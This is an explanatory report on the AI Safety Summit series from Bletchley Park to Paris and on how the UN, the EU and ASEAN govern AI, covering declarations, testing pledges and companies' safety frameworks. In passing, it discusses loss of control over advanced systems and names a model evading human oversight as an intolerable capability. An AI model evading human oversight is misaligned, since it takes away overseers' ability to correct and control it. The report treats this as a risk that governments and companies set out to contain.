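# The UK AI Safety Summit and the AI governance work of the UN, the EU and ASEAN

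## Four forums and the powers each one has

The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Ministers, company executives and researchers met to discuss the dangers of the most capable AI models. Later summits in the series took place in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and another is due in Geneva in June 2027.

In the same months as the UK summit, the United Nations (UN) was setting up a group of experts to advise on international AI governance, the European Union (EU) was negotiating an AI law, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) was drafting a voluntary AI guide for companies. The summit and these three bodies are all forums, meaning standing bodies or recurring meetings in which governments discuss or set rules on AI. Of the four, only the EU can make rules that companies have to obey.

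### Terms

The UK summit was about frontier AI. The government's introductory paper, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined this as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. In November 2023 that meant OpenAI's GPT-4 and its equivalents. The definition sets no threshold for computing power or test scores, so a model no longer counts as frontier AI once better ones overtake it.

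A court or regulator can enforce a binding rule, such as the EU's AI Act. Binding rules can still be short-lived. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers to notify the US government when they trained models that posed risks to national security, the economy or public health, and to share their safety test results, according to the law firm Jones Day's *President Biden Issues Executive Order* (2023). His successor rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST.

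Voluntary commitments rely on companies' concern for their reputations. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 technology companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation*, the companies agreed to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a risk intolerable, and not to deploy models that crossed them. The commitments do not give any regulator the power to punish a company that breaks them.

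National or regional rules are interoperable when they stay different but compliance work done for one counts towards another. For example, the US and Southeast Asian systems would be interoperable if a regulator in Southeast Asia accepted the paperwork from a risk assessment that a company had done under the US standards agency's voluntary framework. An IBM executive had something like this in mind when he welcomed the close fit between the American framework and the draft ASEAN Guide, in Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* (2023). Harmonisation goes further and makes the rules themselves the same.

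A regime complex is a set of overlapping international bodies that govern one subject, with none in charge of the others. Climate change is the usual example, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists its treaties, UN agencies, scientific assessment bodies, small groups of states and private coalitions. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, predicted that AI would also be governed by a regime complex rather than a single institution. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had applied the term to AI some months before the Bletchley summit, and warned that a self-interested player in a regime complex can forum-shop, taking an issue to whichever body is likely to give the most convenient answer. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*,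 a study of 15 AI governance bodies and instruments, cite earlier work by Cihon and colleagues, who found that fragmentation has real drawbacks but also lets competing forums experiment and adapt.

### The summit series

The summits have no founding treaty or charter. A government offers to host one and decides whom to invite and what to discuss. Britain limited its two-day summit to around 100 participants and focused on two kinds of risk. One was misuse, such as using a model to help carry out a biological or cyber attack. The other was loss of control over advanced systems that behave in ways people do not intend.

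That choice left out many risks, including misinformation, bias and mass automation. The UK government argued that existing international processes and national governments could handle those better, and that the summit should be "complementary and not duplicative" of such efforts. It named the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process as already working on other AI risks. The list wasn't meant to be complete, but the absence of the UN, the EU and ASEAN is still striking.

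Michael Frank, in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* from the Washington think tank CSIS, thought the British had considerable freedom to build an agenda around their own national goals, and expected South Korea and France to have the same freedom as the next hosts. The documents a summit produces can be so limited that they don't commit even the host. The UK government published its notes of the roundtable discussions, *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries, 1 November* (2023), as chair of the meeting, and stated in them that they were not a UK policy document.

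Informality has probably helped the summits as well as hurt them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* credits the early results to the unusual format, the regular schedule and the organisers' ability to get concrete promises from governments and companies. A host can try something new without anyone's permission, but later hosts don't have to continue it. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* criticises the fact that the series has no central secretariat or coordinating body, and that the organisers confirmed Switzerland as the 2027 host only at the New Delhi summit. According to GovAI's *The AI Summit Series*, the agenda expanded from the safety of advanced AI to a much wider set of topics over the first three summits, and increasingly overlapped with the work of other forums.

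A summit host also has only its own country's influence to draw on. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, point out that Britain lacks the United States' direct influence over the AI industry, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic size. Britain could bring the participants together, but what happened afterwards depended on them.

### The United Nations General Assembly

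All 193 UN member states sit in the General Assembly. Each has one vote, and none has a veto. According to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*, designated important questions, such as peace and security or the budget, require a two-thirds majority, and other questions require a simple majority. In practice, states negotiate most resolutions informally beforehand and adopt them without a vote.

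The UN General Assembly makes recommendations to states, so a resolution on AI creates no duty that a court could enforce against a government or a company. Better World Campaign's *UN System, Explained* (2025) argues that resolutions still carry political and moral weight because no other body has universal membership. That seems right, but the organisation advocates for the UN, and this weight is hard to measure.

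The Assembly has firmer powers over the UN itself. It approves the UN's budget, and under Article 22 of the UN Charter it can establish whatever subsidiary bodies it needs. In 2025 it used its powers to create a panel of scientists and a yearly meeting of governments, both for AI, but it cannot order a developer to test a model. The Secretary-General, who heads the UN's staff, can also appoint advisers without a resolution.

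### The European Union

The EU has 27 member states, and Article 288 of its treaty sets out the kinds of legal act it can adopt. A regulation is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States" (European Union, 2012). A directive binds governments to a result but lets national authorities choose how to reach it. Recommendations and opinions are not binding.

The AI Act is a regulation, so courts in every member state apply the same text, and no national parliament has to pass its own version first. But the procedure for passing a regulation is slow. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law, and then the elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where ministers of the member states sit, have to agree on the wording. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating it when the Bletchley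 summit opened.

The EU cannot legislate for countries outside it, but it can try to persuade them. Its data protection law from the 2010s became a template for other large economies. Reuters reported that EU officials toured Asian countries in 2023, hoping that the EU's AI rules would become a template too.

### ASEAN

ASEAN was founded in 1967 and had ten members in 2023. The January 2026 reprint of its *2007 Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* lists eleven, with Timor-Leste as the new member. Article 20 makes consultation and consensus the basic principle of decision-making. If members can't reach consensus, the question goes to the ASEAN Summit, the meeting of heads of state or government, which may choose how to make the decision. Serious breaches of the Charter also go to the Summit.

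The ASEAN Charter allows some members to move ahead of the rest under a formula called "ASEAN Minus X", but only in implementing economic commitments and only if there is a consensus to do so. Article 2 also includes the principle that members do not interfere in one another's internal affairs.

ASEAN makes decisions by consensus as its default rule, so one determined government can usually block a common position. The UN General Assembly also seeks consensus, but only out of habit, and its members can outvote a state that holds out.

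ASEAN has no power to make laws, as Reuters wrote in 2023, but Reuters' claim that all its policies are voluntary is too broad. The ASEAN Charter refers to economic agreements with a procedure for settling disputes. These agreements bind the governments that sign them, while companies normally meet them through national legislation. For AI, ASEAN has chosen guidance. The digital ministers responsible for it belong to ASEAN's economic branch, so ASEAN took up AI largely as a question about business.

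### The autumn of 2023

Three more bodies come up often. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich market economies, issued AI Principles in May 2019 that many governments have drawn on. The G7, a group of seven large advanced democracies, ran its own talks on AI, the Hiroshima process, during 2023. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, produced an AI convention in 2024 that binds the states that ratify it.

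Most of these efforts came to a head within a few weeks:

- 11 October: Reuters reported that a confidential draft of the ASEAN Guide was circulating among technology companies, including Meta, IBM and Google. ASEAN ministers had agreed in February that the region needed one, according to The Jakarta Post's *ASEAN to set guardrails on AI with new governance code* (2023).
- 24 October: negotiators for the Parliament and the Council met on the AI Act, made some progress and left the rest for 6 December, as Agence Europe's *Despite progress on foundation models, negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament* records.
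- 26 October: UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched an advisory body on AI with 39 members. On the same day, Verdict noted, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced an AI safety institute, a government body that would test AI models.
- 30 October: the G7 (2023) leaders welcomed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and President Biden signed his executive order.
- 1 and 2 November: the summit met at Bletchley Park.

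The organisers knew about one another. The G7 leaders wrote that they looked forward to the British summit. Guterres, in *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*, said his advisers would consider how to link existing initiatives. Such statements are easy to make, and there was almost no time to act on them, because the summit opened two days after the G7 code was published. One policymaker close to the talks told CSIS that binding international rules were unlikely any time soon, and that the G7 code was meant to supply a common language, first among like-minded allies and later for a broader group.

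The EU's timing was the most awkward, because ministers at Bletchley were discussing frontier AI before the EU had settled what its own law would require of it. On 27 November, EU negotiators were still stuck on foundation models, the general-purpose models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The EU institutions announced a provisional deal on 9 December. ASEAN's digital ministers agreed their guide in early February 2024, as DW's *AI regulations* (2024) reported.

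Where two forums worked on the same thing, one may have used, duplicated or blocked the other's work. Use is the easiest to show because it is often visible in the text. For instance, eucrim's *Spotlight AI Act* notes that the AI Act's negotiators aligned their definition of an AI system with the OECD's. Duplication is harder to establish, since two bodies can cover the same ground for different members and both be useful. Blocking is the most open to dispute. Reuters called the draft ASEAN Guide a setback for the EU's push for harmonised rules, but a Commission spokesperson told the agency that the EU wanted similar principles and was not seeking full harmonisation. If that was the real aim, a region that declined to copy the AI Act hadn't necessarily obstructed the EU.

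Guey and colleagues compare the forums by giving one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The AI Act scores five, the UN's new AI bodies three, and the Bletchley summit and the ASEAN Guide two each. ASEAN's low score is presumably for the Guide alone, since the association itself has a charter, a secretariat and a budget. The scores don't reliably indicate legal force. The OECD's principles, for example, get four points although nobody can enforce them. The table below therefore gives legal force separately.

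| Forum | Members | Legal force on AI | Main subject | Main product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summit series | Whoever the host invites | None; declarations and voluntary commitments | Frontier AI at first, wider since | Bletchley Declaration (2023), Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) |
| UN General Assembly | 193 states | Recommendations; can create and fund UN bodies | AI, development and human rights | UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue |
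| EU | 27 states | Regulations bind governments and companies directly | Safety and fundamental rights in the EU market | AI Act (2024) |
| ASEAN | 11 states (10 in 2023) | Voluntary guidance; members make their own laws | Responsible use of AI by business | ASEAN Guide (2024) |

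## The Bletchley Park summit of November 2023

### Why Britain called it

Rishi Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023, the day he met President Biden at the White House. A week earlier, dozens of AI experts had warned that AI could endanger humanity as pandemics and nuclear weapons do. Ministers argued in the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that Britain was a good host because it ranked third in AI, behind the US and China, and because leaving the EU had freed it to act faster. The EU had by then been working on the AI Act for two years, so the government was partly advertising the summit as a quicker alternative.

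Sunak (2023) gave a fuller explanation in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, six days before the summit. He argued that only the developers were testing their models for safety, and that governments shouldn't rely on companies "marking their own homework". He did not want to rush into regulation, and asked how anyone could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". He first wanted a government team that could test models, and an international statement on the nature of the risks. He was also open about a commercial motive, saying that a country that led on AI safety would attract jobs and investment.

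The British government kept the UN informed. It planned the Security Council's first briefing on AI for July, and in September Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden presented the summit to the General Assembly, according to UN News' *World must pass 'AI stress test', UK Deputy PM says, announcing summit* (2023).

On 4 September the UK government published five objectives for the meeting:

- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and the need for action
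- a process for further international collaboration, including ways to support national and international frameworks
- measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer
- areas for joint safety research, such as evaluating what models can do and developing standards
- a demonstration of how safe AI can do good around the world

None of these required a treaty, a law or a new organisation. The participants could meet most of them by agreeing on a text and a date for the next meeting.

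### The first day

The organisers had planned for around 100 people, but about 150 came, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The guest list that the UK government published the day before had 27 foreign governments, 46 universities and civil society groups, 40 companies and industry bodies, and seven multilateral organisations. The seven included the UN, two of its agencies and the European Commission, but not ASEAN.

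Participants spent much of 1 November in eight roundtables, whose notes appear in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, chaired the one on loss of control. Her group thought that the models of the time posed no existential risk, because they needed human prompting, generally failed at planning towards a goal and could do little in the real world. The group expected later models to improve in all three respects, and they have. It could not rule out an existential threat from future models, and suggested that governments might need to restrict, or even pause, some frontier development, which went much further than anything the governments signed.

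Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, chaired a roundtable on what developers should do as their models grow more capable. Seven developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had published safety policies the week before in response to a British paper on good practice. Participants welcomed the progress but concluded that company policies were only a baseline, and that governments still had to set standards and regulate. Less than a week earlier, the British prime minister had argued against hurrying to regulate.

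### The Bletchley Declaration

The governments released a joint statement the same day, which Britain published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They agreed that frontier AI posed particular risks because people might misuse it or it might not act as its developers intended. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and wrote that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

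The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and each country was to develop its own policies based on those risks. They also promised to support an international research network. They encouraged, but did not require, developers to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The declaration has no budget and creates no body, and the only date it sets is for another meeting in 2024.

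The phrase "existing international fora" appears four times in the declaration. The governments first resolve to cooperate on AI risks in general through such forums "and other relevant initiatives". On frontier AI, they repeat this wording and add future AI safety summits. This divides the work slightly, giving the summits a role on frontier AI and leaving other AI issues to the existing forums and initiatives. The phrase also appears in the passages on the research network and on continuing a global dialogue.

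The Bletchley Declaration refers to international forums without naming them. It mentions the UN only in connection with the Sustainable Development Goals and the EU only in the list of participants. It doesn't mention the OECD, the G7 or ASEAN. This vagueness probably made the declaration easier to sign, since the signatories belonged to different groups and some, including China, were outside the G7 and the OECD. It also meant that no forum was given a task, and governments could cite the declaration whether they wanted to take frontier AI to the UN or keep it away.

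The signatories also accepted, in two passages, that countries might act differently because of "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". One passage is about sorting AI risks into categories, as the EU's draft AI Act did. The governments said countries could do this "where appropriate" and reminded them to consider a "pro-innovation" approach. Signing therefore did not require the EU to change its bill or Singapore and Indonesia to promise one of their own.

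### The testing pledge of 2 November

On the second day Sunak chaired a smaller meeting of political leaders, chief executives of the leading AI companies and a few civil society groups. The leaders included Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, Giorgia Meloni of Italy and Ursula von der Leyen, who heads the European Commission. Cuéllar (2023), then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, was also there. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, he recalls a discussion of questions nobody could yet answer, such as what level of capability makes a model dangerous and how to check that countries keep their word.

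The outcome was a chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). It lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies, counting Google DeepMind separately from Google. The governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models before and after release for dangers to national security, public safety and society.

Under the plan, each government would ensure that models built in its own country were tested. It would then share the results with countries where the models would be used, if it could do so safely. Eight of the ten companies were American, so most of the responsibility fell on the US government. Countries without a frontier developer, which meant nearly all of ASEAN and most of the EU, would depend on other governments' willingness to share results.

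The commitments are heavily hedged. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest in testing, and shared standards are to follow "in due course". In the chair's summary, companies agree to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models. Neither document sets out what happens if a model fails its tests or a company refuses access. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, nonetheless called the outcome a "landmark agreement".

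China, Brazil, India and Indonesia signed the declaration, but none of them is listed on the testing statement. Cuéllar therefore overstates the commitment to testing before release when he credits it to all 28 governments, including these four.

Some of the governments that joined wanted more. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability". Von der Leyen called for independent scientists, widely accepted tests, an investigation of every significant AI incident and an alert system. The summit had started work on the first two.

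The chair's summary also lists eight "more ambitious policies" that participants agreed to take up again at later summits. Several people suggested that voluntary commitments would need a legal or regulatory footing in due course. Another suggestion was to reverse the burden of proof, so that governments would presume a model dangerous until its developer had shown it to be safe. This could apply to all current models, or only to those above some threshold of capability, and it would create "gates" that a model had to pass before release. Participants also discussed:

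- government tests early in a model's training, before it is finished
- limits on how often a model may fail or surprise its users
- an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure

The remaining items were open-source models, election interference and fair access to AI's benefits. Of all these ideas, the legal footing is the easiest to trace after the summit. The companies' promises at Seoul six months later were again voluntary, while the EU imposed legal duties on developers through a process it had started before the summit.

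### What the chair wrote about the UN and others

The chair's summary is more specific about other forums than the declaration is, perhaps because Britain could write it alone. Ministers saw "potential for complementarity" between the scientific report they had just commissioned and the work of the UN's AI advisory body, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. Participants also welcomed the diverse membership of the advisory body, which Guterres had launched only a week earlier and which had not yet produced work they could judge.

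Other passages describe the AI ethics recommendation from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, as the one with the widest international reach, and mention the African Union's planned AI strategy. The EU's AI Act appears as one of several domestic frameworks, alongside those of the US and China. ASEAN's draft guide is not mentioned. Many participants thought that rules could be interoperable without being uniform, a view that would have suited both the EU and ASEAN, which were about to take very different approaches.

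Guterres, who attended on the second day, wanted the UN to have a larger role. He described it as an "inclusive, equitable and universal platform for coordination on AI governance" (UN News, *At UK's AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight*, 2023). He argued that AI demanded new solutions but not new principles, because the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights already supplied the principles (Guterres, *Secretary-General's Statement at the UK AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

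Sunak and Guterres met that day. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with Secretary-General of the United Nations António Guterres* (2023), Sunak looked forward to the UN advisers' recommendations and expected the summit's discussions and the scientific report to inform them. So Sunak saw the summit as a source of evidence for the UN, while Guterres viewed the UN as the place to combine everyone's efforts. These views are compatible, but neither leader could make the other's forum cooperate.

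The summit's one solid link to the UN was Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist whom Britain had asked to lead the scientific report and who already sat on a UN scientific advisory board. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, called for an international AI organisation under the UN, according to CSIS. The declaration does not propose one, although South Korea was about to co-host the next summit.

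### How far the memberships overlapped

Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed the declaration. The table compares these endorsers, and those of the testing statement, with the members of the UN, the EU and ASEAN.

| Forum | Declaration, 1 November | Testing statement, 2 November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UN (193 members) | 28, about 15% | 10, about 5% |
| EU (27 members) | 6, plus the EU itself | 3, plus the EU itself |
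| ASEAN (10 members in 2023) | 3 | 1 |

The six EU states were France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. The ASEAN states were Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore, of which only Singapore joined the testing statement. New Zealand was on the published guest list but did not join the declaration until October 2024. Chile joined the declaration although it was not on the guest list.

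The summit was more significant than the number of participating states suggests. In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government told MPs that the signatories represented a majority of the world's population and economy. This is plausible, since they included China, India, the US and the EU. But 165 UN members had no part in the text, so a forum that claims to represent everyone could not simply adopt it.

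The low figure for the EU matters less than the one for ASEAN, because the EU signed as a body and von der Leyen spoke for it, which gave the 21 absent member states some representation. Nobody signed for ASEAN, and seven of its members, including Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam, were absent. When ASEAN's ministers agreed on their guide three months later, most of them came from governments that had taken no part in Bletchley.

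### China at the summit

Some British lawmakers had objected to inviting China, which they saw as a rival and a military threat. Sunak replied that no serious AI strategy could leave out a leading AI power. China signed the declaration, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the roundtable on sudden advances in AI capability, and Alibaba and Tencent were on the guest list. CSIS thought that China's endorsement gave the two sides a common language for discussing shared interests. This was a modest gain, since the declaration committed neither China nor any other signatory to anything difficult.

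Vice Minister of Science and Technology Wu Zhaohui led the Chinese delegation. According to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*, he asked for developing countries to have more representation and a stronger voice in AI governance, and for help in closing the gap in their capacity to govern AI. He also wanted developers to share AI with the public on open-source terms. The delegation promoted China's Global AI Governance Initiative, launched in Beijing two weeks earlier, and offered to contribute to a mechanism with "universal participation", as Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) reports. An invitation-only summit could not offer universal participation, and the UN was the obvious candidate to do so.

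The declaration included part of what Wu asked for. Its signatories welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity and address the development gap, which other delegates had also wanted. Britain, Canada, the US, the Gates Foundation and other partners also announced an £80 million programme for AI development work in Africa. The declaration left out open-source access. Yi reported that his roundtable worried about releasing powerful models openly, so the Chinese participants did not all emphasize the same thing.

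Britain left China off the list of "like-minded" governments for the second day. Dowden had told Bloomberg that some sessions were for like-minded countries, so "it might not be appropriate for China to join". Wu was missing from the group photograph, but his ministry then announced that he had attended the ministerial meeting, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*. China joined the summit's general statement about risk but did not back the testing plan, the only arrangement under which governments would examine actual models, and the ministry would not explain why.

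### The criticisms and what came of them

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak calling the summit "a missed opportunity". *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists trade union federations, Amnesty International and Mozilla among the signatories. The signatories objected to a "closed door event" where the companies building frontier AI helped shape the rules, while the workers and communities most affected by AI had almost no place.

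Hall and Ray (2023) made a related but friendlier complaint in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*. Wendy Hall, who had just joined the UN's advisory body, and Trisha Ray credited Britain with including governments from poorer countries, but judged those countries' non-government representation "middling at best". Participants from outside government had learned of their invitations a month or less before the summit, when a British visa took three weeks on average. According to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023), half of the 40 industry bodies had their headquarters in the US.

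Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, had defended its limited size in advance. He wrote that the venue was small, that the meeting needed focus, and that the aim was to scrutinise the companies with potentially dangerous systems, not to "pull up the drawbridge" (UKTN, *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'*, 2023). The government also held four public events beforehand with bodies such as the Royal Society and promised to use the results in its planning.

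The next summit, in Seoul, included fewer governments, which makes the small size of the Bletchley meeting harder to defend. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists 20 governments, down from 28 at Bletchley, and three multilateral organisations, down from seven. Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria attended Bletchley but are not on the Seoul list. Later hosts widened participation, but the Seoul list suggests the critics were right that this wouldn't happen automatically.

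The letter's other main complaint was that the summit dwelt on remote dangers while algorithms were already being used to fire workers and profile loan applicants. Civil society participants at the summit shared this concern and, in CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), urged governments to prioritise regulating well-established harms. The government replied that other forums and national governments were dealing with those harms, and that work on one kind of risk did not exclude work on the other. One of the eight roundtables was about AI's effects on society, and the chair recorded calls to tackle present harms with the same urgency as future ones.

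That reply depends on the other forums doing their part, and to some extent they did. The Council of Europe, which Britain had named, produced its AI convention in 2024, and the EU passed the AI Act. But the AI Act is not British law, and the groups and unions that had organised the letter were British.

Hall and Ray also suspected that governments found it easier to agree on vague long-term risks than on disinformation or copyright. If so, the agreement at Bletchley is weaker evidence of cooperation than it seemed, because the governments left the most divisive subjects to others.

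Other critics pointed out that nobody could enforce any of it. Martha Bennett of the research firm Forrester told ITPro that the declaration "isn't going to have any real impact on how AI is regulated". She saw more substance in the EU's AI Act, the US executive order and the G7's principles and code. Sunak's answer, which he had given before the summit, was that governments had to understand the technology before they could write good laws for it. Ciaran Martin, an Oxford professor, defended the event in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023), arguing that "the alternative was nothing" rather than a better summit.

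Bennett was right about the declaration, which did not oblige anyone to regulate. Of her alternatives, only the AI Act became a binding rule that is still in force. The G7 texts were voluntary, and the US executive order lasted less than 15 months.

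## The later summits, from Seoul to Geneva

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met by video on the first day, and ministers met in Seoul on the second. The hosts kept frontier AI on the agenda but made innovation and inclusivity equal goals with safety, so the summits' scope began to widen six months after Bletchley.

The governments produced two main texts. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement the next day, according to the Australian government's page on *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China signed neither text. Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria signed the ministerial statement although they are not on the British list of participants, so fewer governments dropped out after Bletchley than that list suggests.

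The ministers went further than the leaders. They described capabilities that might make a model intolerable, such as giving terrorists meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or evading human oversight. They also planned to work out shared thresholds for such risks. The British announcement *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* said governments would develop proposals with companies, civil society and academics before the next summit in France, and called this a first step towards global standards for specific AI risks.

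### What the companies promised

The most specific promises at Seoul came from companies. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day, and AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The British government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists four more companies that had joined by 7 February 2025. Magic and Nvidia from the United States and 01.AI and MiniMax from China brought the total to 20, which does not include DeepSeek or Alibaba.

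The core of the commitments is a procedure in four steps. Each company promised to:

1. assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training
2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and monitor how close its models are to them
3. explain how its safeguards will keep risks below the thresholds, including how it will protect unreleased models from theft
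4. set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all"

The last promise applies when no safeguard can bring the risk back under the threshold. It covers development as well as release, which matters because a company can use a dangerous model internally, or have it stolen, without releasing it.

Each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". The thresholds should also align with any relevant international agreements that the home government has joined. In May 2024 no such agreement contained a threshold for frontier AI. The ministers' plan for shared thresholds could have produced one, and the companies' promise would then have committed them to align their own thresholds with it.

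Every signatory also promised to publish a safety framework explaining all this before the French summit. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, gives the deadline as 10 February 2025, the day the summit opened.

### How many companies complied

The research group METR compared three company safety policies in its first review, in August 2024. By December 2025 there were twelve, according to the updated version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Ten came from the original 16 signatories and two from the four that joined later. The Seoul deadline probably contributed to this increase, although a few companies had started before it was set.

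Eight signatories had not published a framework. An earlier list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names them as 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai, IBM and Samsung. IBM had summarised its existing practices without addressing severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. All eight had promised to publish, with no exemption for companies behind the frontier, though some could argue that they had nothing to report because the commitments cover only frontier models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that all three Chinese signatories are among the eight.

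Not all of the twelve published policies contain the elements that the companies promised at Seoul. In METR's comparison, nine have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting a release and eight have conditions for halting development. Only six have all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. On this reading, fewer than a third of the 20 signatories had put the central promise in writing by the end of 2025.

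Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a French non-profit, examined how much the twelve documents commit each company to do in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, mostly because the thresholds used words like "severe" without a measurable condition. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so standards could slip across the industry without any company breaking its own rules.

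Those scores are harsh on a young field. The nuclear industry had decades of practice and several accidents to learn from, and the scores rate companies' documents rather than their conduct. SaferAI's comparison with existing practice among AI companies is more useful. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

In July 2026, the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that even the leaders in safety practice were retreating from earlier commitments. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated their commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. These are four of the six companies whose policies had contained all three elements. The institute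 has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and chose reviewers who largely share its concerns, as Axios notes. However, the SaferAI researchers had also found some weakening seven months earlier, using a different method.

The commitments allow companies to change their approach as the science develops if they publicly explain the changes and give their reasons. So a weaker policy doesn't necessarily break a promise. But Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened "without clear justification", which is hard to reconcile with what the companies signed.

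Lawmakers have since made parts of the promise enforceable. The EU's Code of Practice requires its signatories to give regulators a safety framework, and California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one. Stelling and colleagues report that California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

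### Paris, February 2025

France and India co-chaired the third summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The French dropped "safety" from the title and called it the AI Action Summit. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to show that France and Europe could compete in AI, and he announced €109 billion of planned investment in the French AI industry. The programme had five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust (which included safety), and global governance.

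Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the resulting *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The signatories included China, which had not joined the Seoul texts, all 27 EU states and four ASEAN members: Cambodia, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. The statement's priorities include narrowing digital divides, avoiding concentrated markets, protecting workers and limiting AI's use of energy.

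The statement acknowledged other forums much more openly than the Bletchley Declaration had. It built on the UN General Assembly's resolutions on AI, UNESCO's ethics recommendation, the African Union's strategy and the work of the OECD, the Council of Europe, the EU, the G7 and the G20. The list does not include ASEAN, whose guide was a year old by then.

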